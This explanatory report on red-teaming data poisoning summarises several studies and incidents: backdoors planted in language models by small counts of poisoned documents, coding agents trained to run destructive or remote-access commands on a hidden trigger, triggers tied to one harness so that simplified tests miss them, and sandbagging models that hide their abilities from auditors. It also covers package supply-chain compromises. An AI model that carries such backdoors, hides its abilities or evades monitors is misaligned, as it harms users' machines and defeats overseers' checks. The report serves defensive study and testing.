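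Better methods, such as a better success criterion, will not help much if managers don't want bad news, as with the manager who wanted the blue team to win. Ren and colleagues point out that organisations have a reason to keep results quiet, since publishing them could damage their reputation, and that a company can adopt a safety policy without changing its practice.

A poisoning exercise can also look impressive while revealing little about the system. If a team gives itself full control of the training data, plants a backdoor and reports a 90% success rate, it may have shown only that the model learns from its training data. The result is more informative if the team decides in advance what access the attacker has and sends the poisoned data through the real controls. The owner should decide before the attack which result would delay the model's next release.

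## How much access an attacker needs: the 250-document experiment and a hijacked software package

The water utility's red team had to limit how many recordings it could poison. The best-known evidence for setting such a limit low is an experiment on language models that Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested. The researchers put those documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to gain access first. Attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM, two software packages that AI developers use, show one way to do that.

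### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoned pre-training usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so the same percentage means more poisoned documents, and attacking a very large model looked impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still work as models grew.

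The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount, to vary the data while keeping model size fixed. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight combinations of model and dataset. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

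The researchers used a harmless backdoor, designed to make the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a fixed string of characters, called the trigger, and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, before a model learns to follow instructions.

Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of N tokens it is

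perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is on average as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two. They regarded an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

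With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model size and every amount of data. The attack failed with 100 documents. The minimum for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, but the researchers tested no numbers in between.

### Count against percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its training data. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data, a share that earlier research had assumed.

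| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The failed attacks are also evidence that the percentage of poisoned data doesn't decide whether an attack works. Attacks on the smallest model failed with 100 documents, which were 0.0014% of its training data, but a share almost nine times smaller was enough for the largest model.

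Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out the dilution by clean data. The runs with half and double the data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because the result stayed similar when only the amount of data changed. Fine-tuning gave the same picture. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot model, on datasets of different sizes, in which poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted the formula

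attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the weak effect of n is visible in the raw results too.

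The percentage of poisoned data may still matter for a different kind of damage, the loss of general writing ability. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that corrupting part of a model's training data raises its perplexity on clean text by a relative amount of roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. They needed larger shares of poison than backdoor research uses, and they tested no backdoors, so their result doesn't contradict the 250-document finding. It helps explain why general quality checks miss such a small attack, since the expected loss of quality at a share of 0.00016% is tiny.

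### What a constant count changes in a threat model

If an attacker needs 0.1% of the data, the owner of a large model mainly has to worry about insiders and sources that supply a lot of text, such as Wikipedia. The 6.5% of Wikipedia that attackers could reportedly poison would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models, according to an estimate that Souly and colleagues cite. If 250 documents are enough, small sources matter too. A source that supplies only 0.001% of 260 billion tokens still contributes about 1,500 documents of that length, six times as many as the attack needs. A red team therefore shouldn't exclude a source just because it is small.

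The owner also can't make the attack harder by adding more clean data, and random spot checks hardly help. If documents in the largest dataset average 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 260 million documents. An inspector who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

However, 250 is the number of documents that have to reach training, and an attacker may have to publish many more. If a developer's filters and deduplication let through one poisoned page in 20, the attacker has to publish 5,000 pages. The experiment provides no estimate of that rate, because the researchers added the poisoned documents after any filtering. Of the utility's five stages, they tested the third and assumed success at the first two.

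A red team should state its limit as a number of records and try several numbers, including one low enough to fail. The 250 figure doesn't carry over to the utility, whose pump model is not a language model. Even within one model, the number can vary a lot. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights. An exercise on a copy of the pipeline must therefore use the same training settings as the original.

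### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues ended the 250-document experiment after pre-training and did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic later training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest current models, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

The researchers did run a small test with the language-switching backdoor. They trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, to imitate the safety training that teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. With Pythia, an open research model, the rate fell almost to zero. But the researchers knew which bad behaviour to train against, unlike a developer whose model has an unknown backdoor.

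Two follow-ups from 2026 reached opposite results on whether a backdoor survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a far more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs a command that serves the attacker when the trigger appears. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer.

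The clean training had three stages: fine-tuning on good examples, preference training (in which the model learns which of two answers is better), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The smallest model reached only 13.1%. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

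The 92.7% rate was for a trigger of ordinary text, a kind of file path that could turn up in everyday work. The rate was 10.5% for a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. A red team that tries only strange-looking triggers could therefore underestimate the risk. The poison itself can also read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter that looks for odd formatting may miss it.

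These rates are also higher than single attempts would give, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one produced the command. If the attempts were independent, an 8% chance on each would give about a 93% chance of at least one success. This way of counting is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger, but the rates are not directly comparable with the 90% that the utility's red team measured on single trials.

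Models of every size in their study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the study doesn't test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data. The main dose, 0.1%, was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, and at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero. That amount is close to the 420,000 tokens of the earlier experiment, but a rate above zero is a much weaker result than reliable gibberish. A model may need more examples to learn to run a hidden command than to produce gibberish.

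*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, in models of three sizes. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 (2%) was enough for a success rate of over 90% on prompts with the trigger before the preference training.

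Both studies took their preference data from the same public collection, in which people compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harm. The results may differ because later training removes a backdoor when it teaches the opposite behaviour. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a backdoor that undermines refusals, but has little to do with computer commands. The test with German questions fits this explanation, although nobody has tested it across all three studies, which also differ in when the poison entered training. A red team can't assume that either result holds for its own system, so the exercise has to include every training stage up to the released model.

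### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is a free package for training and running computer-vision models, for example to detect objects in images. Developers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python software. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious releases there. The releases installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. They were available for more than 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

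The attacker got in through the build system, which automatically turns source code into a finished package. Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that can keep files from earlier jobs in a cache to save time. The attacker tampered with this cache, so malicious code entered the package during the build, as PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains. Reviewing the public source code would not have revealed it. Security researchers call this technique "cache poisoning", but it is unrelated to poisoning training data.

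*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that users found the problem. One noticed that the published package differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that a processor was running at 100%. The processor was that busy only because mining uses so much computing power, and code that changed a few image labels would not have slowed anyone's computer.

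After the first two malicious releases, the attacker published two more using an old access token (a kind of password for programs) that nobody had revoked. PyPI's investigators could tell the two rounds apart because the project used attestations, signed records of which build process produced a package. Only the first two releases had them, which suggested that those came through the build system and the last two were published with a stolen token.

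PyPI removed all four releases. It also began working on ways to detect long-unused tokens and to warn projects whose settings don't require approval before publication. It advised developers to avoid shared caches when building releases, specify exact versions of the software they depend on, and replace permanent tokens with credentials that expire quickly.

### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a common way to call more than 100 language models, suffered two attacks in 2026. In the first, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on 24 March, using credentials stolen through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build process used to scan software for known weaknesses. Attackers had tampered with Trivy five days earlier, according to the security company Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

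The malware searched for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. As with Ultralytics, a side effect led to its discovery. According to Snyk, a bug made the malware start copies of itself until a developer's computer ran out of memory, and the developer traced the problem to the new package.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. The first warning from a user came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the store and gives the time of each step. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were unaffected because it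 specifies exact versions.

LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) describes how the company's team then checked its last 20 versions for signs of tampering and an outside firm reviewed the result. The company also introduced a new release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. But on 21 October, an attacker used the company's own release process to build, sign and publish another malicious version.

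In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace this second attack to a master key that the company accidentally made public in May. The attacker used the key to get three GitHub tokens, and used those to reach the release process. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file but never revoked the key. Martin cites an estimate by Wiz, a cloud security company, of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could access.

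The October attack also shows that a signature, like a checksum, doesn't reveal changes made before publication. LiteLLM's own release process signed the malicious version, while for Ultralytics, missing attestations showed that something was wrong with the last two releases. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a permanent signing key to steal. This change still wouldn't protect users from an attacker who controls the release process.

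### From a hijacked package to a poisoned model

The experiments show that a small amount of bad data can change a model, but the researchers gave themselves access to that data. The attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM show that outsiders can get their code onto AI developers' computers. However, the published accounts describe conventional malware that mined cryptocurrency or stole credentials, and none reports altered training data or weights. Money is one likely reason, since stolen credentials are useful within hours, while a backdoor is useful only if a victim trains a model, deploys it and the trigger later appears in the model's input.

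The same access could still be enough to poison a model. Like other tools in the training environment, a hijacked Ultralytics package could probably alter both the training data and the weights. In the fine-tuning experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough in several cases. A program can change that many records almost instantly, so two hours of exposure is plenty of time. The attacker's main difficulties would be understanding the victim's data and getting the changes past later checks.

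The utility should therefore include its software packages and build system in the exercise, along with the contractor's recordings. The risk depends heavily on how the training environment installs packages. If it installs the newest version once a day at a random time, the chance of hitting a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes is about 11%. If it installs packages every hour, it will certainly hit the window. If it uses only fixed versions that someone has checked, the chance is close to zero. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", for example a rule against installing anything less than three days old. That rule would have blocked both attacks on LiteLLM, although urgent security updates need an exception.

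The red team can test this route with a package that does nothing except leave a marker file. It should offer the package only through a private store inside the copied training environment, because a package on the public PyPI could reach thousands of strangers before the team withdrew it. The team then checks whether the environment installs the package, whether the blue team notices, and whether the package has permission to change the training recordings. If the package has that permission, the machine-learning testers can use only that permission to alter a limited number of recordings in the copy, then retrain the model.

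Retesting should cover credentials as well as software. In both the second round at Ultralytics and the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used a credential that should already have been revoked. After the utility reports that it has repaired a weakness, the red team should try every password, key and token it obtained during the exercise, and consider the repair unfinished if any of them still works.

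## Microsoft's tests of coding agents trained on poisoned data

A poisoned model only produces output, so the damage depends on what other software does with that output, whereas a hijacked package can run an attacker's code as soon as somebody installs it. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, includes software that runs commands on the developer's computer. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can exploit this to run an attacker's commands on someone else's machine, which is called remote code execution. The post, which Microsoft published on 12 November, is joint work by the company's AI Red Team and the researchers behind its Defender security products.

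The research paper *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack of this kind, using two backdoored models in three coding agents. It dates from the same month as the post and shares three of its five named authors, Amanda Minnich, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi. The post's other two authors, Amit Eliahu and Dor Edry, did not take part. The paper tests no Defender product, so its success rates don't measure how well Defender works.

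### How a learned flaw becomes a command

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, offers it tools and carries out its requests. Suppose a developer asks for a list of unfinished tasks in a project. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments. Here it might name a search tool and give the word "TODO" as the argument. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model and harness repeat these steps until the model writes a final answer.

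The harness checks that a tool call is well formed, but a call that deletes the project can pass this check as easily as one that searches it. The harness runs both with its own permissions, which are often the same as the user's. Syros and colleagues trained models to produce a valid call of the attacker's choice whenever a trigger appeared. The same flaw in a chatbot without tools would produce text that the user could ignore, whereas the damage from an agent is limited only by what the agent is allowed to do. The same weights can therefore be harmless in a sealed test environment and dangerous on a laptop that stores cloud passwords.

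The attack in *Kerkoporta* is a case of model poisoning that requires no break-in. The attacker downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can use freely, fine-tunes it on poisoned examples and publishes it as an improved coding model. After that, the attacker has no control over who uses the model or in which harness. The trigger has to appear later in something the agent reads, such as the name of a file in a project.

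### Building the poisoned models

The researchers chose Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with about 4 and 9 billion parameters, because models of this size run on ordinary hardware. Each training example was the record of a whole agent session. To get clean examples, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run a larger Qwen model on a public collection of programming tasks, and kept about 2,400 sessions in which the model solved the task.

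To poison a session, the researchers inserted a made-up keyword, the trigger, into the result of one tool call and rewrote the agent's next step to include the malicious call. They also added a remark that the trigger had appeared to the model's reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. In two versions of the attack, the rest of the session was unchanged, so the model also learned to finish the user's task. In the third, the malicious call deleted the project, which ended the session.

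A model trained only on such examples might learn to attack after any similar tool result. The researchers therefore paired each poisoned session with a counterfactual, the same session without the keyword and the malicious call. They defined the poison rate ρ as the number of poisoned sessions divided by the number of clean ones, leaving out the counterfactuals. With c counterfactuals for each poisoned session, the poisoned share of the whole training set is

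ρ ÷ (1 + (1 + c)ρ).

With c = 1, a rate of 50% (about 1,200 poisoned sessions) means that 25% of the training set is poisoned. A rate of 25% (about 600 sessions) means that about 17% is poisoned.

This fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary programming, which could deter users. The researchers reversed much of this decline with a short round of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 tasks whose results a program could check. Fine-tuning took one data-centre graphics processor and the repair took four, so the computing requirements would not have stopped a small criminal group, though designing the examples was harder.

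### What happened on the host machine

Syros and colleagues ran the main test on five public code repositories that had not been used in training. The tasks were harmless, such as describing how a project organises its tests. They hid the keyword in a file name or inside a file, where the agent would come across it while working. They ran each task 20 times with the keyword and 20 times without it.

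One of the three malicious calls deleted the project's files. Another changed a start-up file so that the computer sent the attacker every command run afterwards. The third opened a connection through which the attacker could control the machine. The table shows how often each effect occurred in Claude Code. The middle columns give the average rates across the five repositories, counting only runs in which the agent came across the keyword. The last column gives the number of successes in all 100 runs, calculated from the paper's results for each repository.

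| Effect | Model | Success at 25% poison rate | Success at 50% poison rate | Successes in 100 runs at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the project | 4B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 79 |
| Deletes the project | 9B | 49.2% | 94.0% | 90 |
| Reports commands to the attacker | 4B | 32.7% | 94.8% | 85 |
| Reports commands to the attacker | 9B | 58.4% | 84.1% | 82 |
| Opens a remote connection | 4B | 44.3% | 89.7% | 83 |
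| Opens a remote connection | 9B | 57.9% | 89.0% | 88 |

The last column is lower because the agent sometimes finished without seeing the keyword. In one repository, the smaller model found it in only 11 of 20 runs, and the attack succeeded in all 11. A system owner needs the figure for all runs, but even this figure assumes that somebody has installed the poisoned model and placed the keyword in the project.

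The training set contained far more poison than the experiments with 250 documents. At poison rates of 10% or less, which is at most about 240 sessions, the attack that reports commands never succeeded with either model in the new repositories. This result is hard to compare with the 250-document experiments, because they poisoned pre-training and aimed to make the model output gibberish, while this attack poisons fine-tuning and has to produce a working command in an unfamiliar project. The researchers also kept the number of clean sessions fixed, so they could not tell whether success depended on the number of poisoned sessions or on their share of the training set.

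A high poison rate is no obstacle for someone who publishes a finished checkpoint, because they control the whole training set, but it would be a serious obstacle for someone who can only slip examples into another company's data. *Kerkoporta* is therefore good evidence that poisoned checkpoints are dangerous, but weaker evidence that poisoned datasets, the other route in *Trained to betray*, are. Someone who publishes a complete fine-tuning dataset falls in between, since a customer may mix it with cleaner data. Hu and colleagues used a much lower poison rate and their agent backdoor survived later clean training, but they planted it in pre-training and tested single commands instead of long sessions.

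### What a test of the model alone would have missed

On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 31.0% before the attack, 24.1% after the poisoned fine-tuning and 35.6% after the repair. The backdoor survived the repair, with a success rate of 94.8% before it and 96.2% after. Someone choosing a coding model would probably look at benchmark scores first, and on these scores would have preferred the repaired model, which still had the backdoor, to the original.

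That comparison makes the attack look slightly more successful than it was, because the original model did not get the extra reinforcement learning, which might have improved it too. The larger model recovered less well. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, it scored 54.3% before the attack and 47.3% at the end. Most of that gap came from runs that exceeded the time limit, and without them the scores were 59.2% and 57.9%. A careful evaluator might have noticed that the model was slow, but slowness is weak evidence of a backdoor.

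Running the model without the trigger keyword would have revealed almost nothing either. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, effect and poison rate, the model never made the malicious call in 100 runs without the keyword, though the true rate in each could still be as high as 3.7% by the Wilson interval. Users might have noticed the malicious calls in the remaining combination, where the model made them in 5 of 100 runs, all in the same repository.

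Even a team that knew the keyword could have missed the backdoor by testing in the wrong harness. In a separate comparison, the smaller model's success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in an open-source harness called Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. For the larger model, the rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. Codex uses a different format for shell commands, which Syros and colleagues think is the likely reason for its lower rates. In one of the five repositories, neither model ever succeeded in Codex.

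The researchers then made the harness part of the trigger. They trained models to attack only if the keyword was present and the harness also offered a particular tool, chosen because only Claude Code has it. With the tool available, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. Without the tool, or in Pi, it never succeeded. The full version of Claude Code has about 40 tools, and the researchers removed most of them from their benchmark setup to keep it light. A red team that simplified its setup in the same way could remove the tool that the backdoor needs and so fail to trigger it.

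Testing the model alone can also exaggerate the danger. In the weakest attack in the table, the smaller model produced the malicious call in 41.3% of cases, but the call had its intended effect in only 32.7%, because the model sometimes copied the command wrongly. Testing only on tasks from the same collection as the training data can exaggerate the danger too. On tasks held back from that collection, every attack in the table succeeded at least 85.9% of the time, including those at the 25% poison rate that did much worse in new repositories. The utility's red team would make the same mistake if it planted a backdoor using recordings from one group of pumps and then tested it only on those pumps.

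### Which defences might notice

The user is unlikely to notice the malicious call from the agent's answer. In an example from *Kerkoporta*, the agent makes the call alongside the search it was asked for, and its final reply mentions only the search.

The model's reasoning reveals the attack. The researchers trained the models to "acknowledge the trigger and emit the payload", and the backdoor depended on the acknowledgement. When they left it out of the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate in new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Someone who read the reasoning would therefore have had a fair chance of catching the attack, although the researchers did not test such a monitor. This defence may not last, because they cite other work from 2026, by Severi and colleagues, in which a poisoned model gave the attacker's chosen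 output while its reasoning looked innocent.

Syros and colleagues recommend checking where a model comes from, screening its behaviour, isolating the agent, giving it as few permissions as possible and testing it in the harness people will use. They didn't measure how well any of these steps works. They also left out sessions where a person intervenes, so their results don't show how many of the malicious commands a developer would have approved.

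The three effects suggest which controls would help. An isolated environment with no network access would stop the agent from reporting commands or opening a connection to the attacker. It wouldn't protect the project's files, because a coding agent has to be able to change them, but they could be restored from a backup. Few coding tasks require write access to start-up files, so removing it would block the second attack even if the network stayed open.

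Microsoft has also studied how to detect backdoors in the model itself, including in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026). The later *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can backdoor a capable agent, and that advanced AI agents can find such edits. *Kerkoporta* instead uses fine-tuning to plant its backdoor, so methods that find a few edited neurons may not work on it.

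*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how later fine-tuning affects backdoors in tool-using agents, and found that it can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it. Testers should therefore retest a model after a fix and look for any unexpected action following the trigger, since checking only for the original command could miss a backdoor that has changed.

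### Why model specialists worked with threat researchers

Training a model to issue a hidden command takes expertise in machine learning, but the command's effects are familiar to people who investigate ordinary break-ins. A program deletes hundreds of files, changes a start-up file or opens an unexpected connection. Security software can watch for such events without identifying a model as their cause. But coding agents also change files and run commands all day for legitimate reasons, so somebody has to work out which events are suspicious. This is probably why the AI Red Team and Defender's researchers worked together on *Trained to betray*.

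Edry also co-wrote *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents* (Oren and Edry, 2026), which describes laboratory research on device code phishing. In this technique, an attacker persuades someone to approve a login that is really the attacker's. Oren and Edry show that this conventional technique extends to coding agents, using GitHub's Copilot CLI as their example. A company that defended its agents only against poisoned models would still be vulnerable to device code phishing.

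Before coding agents were common, the AI Red Team had already argued for testing whole systems. Its January 2025 paper, "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products", whose first two authors are Bullwinkel and Minnich, describes each exercise by the system, the attacker, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the resulting harm. It advises teams to start from what the system can do and where people use it. In one case, a video-processing application contained an outdated software component, and an attacker could reach internal resources with a specially made video file, without tricking a model. More generally, the paper argues that simple attacks on a system often work better than mathematically sophisticated attacks on a model.

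*Kerkoporta* complicates that advice, because planting its backdoor took a carefully designed training set and two kinds of training. Syros and colleagues conclude that agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, though they expect this to get easier. Attackers now have more to gain, since a model that runs commands is more useful to corrupt than one that only writes text. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft identifies seven new ways AI agents can be hacked* (2026), Microsoft added seven failure modes for agents, including supply-chain compromise, to those it had published the year before. Its reasons included how quickly agents had spread and a larger number of real findings. Researchers at the software company ServiceNow had already warned of hidden triggers in agents, as Boisvert, Puri and Drouin describe in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*.

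### Where the findings go

Microsoft has several established processes that could handle a poisoning finding. The first is threat modelling, in which engineers list what could go wrong with a product while they are still designing it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* includes training data stores and the computers that host them in this exercise, and tells engineers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its supplier. A separate Microsoft guide to risk assessment sets out controls for collecting and processing data and for training and deploying models.

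The threat-modelling guide refers readers to a "bug bar" for deciding how serious a reported weakness is. The bug bar is part of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the security practices its engineers follow when they build software. *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) already recommended one to people who respond to security incidents. The current supplement for machine learning lists data poisoning among the threats and covers only deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. It therefore follows the view that a finding requires an adversary.

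In August 2023 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of weaknesses in the company's products, added AI to its published severity ratings. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) says the purpose is to make its assessments clearer to outsiders. The centre uses the classification to sort reports, and also considers how easy a weakness is to exploit. One category, "inference manipulation", covers attacks that change the model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. This includes prompt injection but not a planted backdoor, because a backdoor changes the model's weights. The distinction matters for the repair, as it does with the altered stop signs.

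A checkpoint like the ones in *Kerkoporta* would be hard to handle under these arrangements, because it isn't clear who is responsible for fixing it. The severity ratings apply to Microsoft's own products and services. If one of these downloaded and ran the poisoned model, the response centre could send the report to that product's team. If a customer's engineer downloaded the model from a public website and ran it in another company's harness, there might be no Microsoft product to repair, and the customer would need a warning and a way to detect the attack. The threat-modelling guide would also be less useful to that engineer, because its advice is to distrust the training data, which the engineer never sees.

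These documents show what Microsoft tells its engineers and how it intends to rate reports, but not how many poisoning findings it has received, how it rated them or how long the repairs took. NetSPI, an outside contractor, describes helping Microsoft build a standard framework for AI security tests and says the work covered more than 70 products. Its account confirms that Microsoft uses outside specialists as well as internal teams. But NetSPI sells such tests, and the number of products covered doesn't show how thoroughly anyone examined the products' training.

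The threat-modelling guide also calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because standard detection methods are lacking. That is a reason to worry about undetected attacks, but not evidence that they are common.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject. It files *Trained to betray* under the Defender product name, and a company that sells security software benefits when customers worry about a new kind of attack. Microsoft also sells GitHub Copilot, whose command-line agent *Kerkoporta* names among the leading harnesses but does not test. The paper tests the backdoors only in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, chosen for their wide use. None of this casts doubt on the measured success rates, which are reported with enough detail about data and settings for others to try to repeat them. A claim that a product detects such attacks would need comparable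 evidence, including how many backdoors it missed and how often it raised a false alarm, on models that the product's makers had not poisoned.

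## Blind tests of whether investigators can find a planted flaw

People who plant a backdoor know what to look for, so their finding it again is little evidence that anyone else could. A blind test removes this advantage. One team plants a flaw during training, a second team of investigators tries to find it without being told what it is, and a referee keeps the answers. The test measures how well the investigators can find flaws and helps the system's owner decide how much access to give them. If investigators with the weights find the flaw and those with only a chat window don't, the owner knows to provide the weights.

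### A game with five suspect models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Investigators looked for models that sandbag, which means hiding their abilities during an evaluation. A dishonest developer could use sandbagging to make a dangerous model look harmless. The red team trained these models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, which reverses the usual backdoor design in which a trigger switches the flaw on.

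The red team of three or four people handed over two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much smaller model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was the indentation in the list of tools. It failed with the usual four spaces and regained its ability with two.

The red team also gave the harmless models features that might look suspicious. One overused double negatives and another switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. The third was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed weak for its size. Earlier blind games had no decoys, including the one in the 2025 study "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" by Samuel Marks and others, which inspired this one. Decoys matter because real models have harmless quirks too, and in a test without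 decoys, an investigator who reports every quirk will appear to catch every backdoor.

The blue team, also three or four people, received the weights, the test transcripts and a small model that it knew to be harmless. The team had no training data and no information about how the red team had trained the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each of the two models that were sandbagging and at most 50% to each of the others, with evidence the referee could follow.

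In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% sure that each harmless model had a planted flaw, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and was allowed to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored much of the ability it had been hiding, so the team identified it correctly. The team also cleared one harmless model, but it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak and ended with two of the five models classified correctly.

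Neither score is distinguishable from guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time. The second phase gave the team more time as well as more access, on models it already knew, so the extra correct answer is poor evidence that permission to train helps in general. The way the team caught Cedar is better evidence. In Taylor and colleagues' later analysis, training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it works better as a repair than as a detector. A developer can apply it to every model without first determining which ones are sandbagging.

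The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises. Doing so would probably have exposed Oak, but Taylor and colleagues warn against counting successes found after the answers were known, because investigators under time pressure have to choose among many methods without knowing which will work.

### How much access investigators need

Many customers can only send prompts to a model and read the answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested what auditors can find with only that access. The researchers trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to secretly favour one party, and auditors tried five prompting techniques with increasing amounts of information. Unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, the detection rate was 0% for every technique and every model, even when they knew the conditions under which the loyalty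 appeared. Petri, a tool that holds automated audit conversations, also could not reliably distinguish the disloyal models from ordinary ones.

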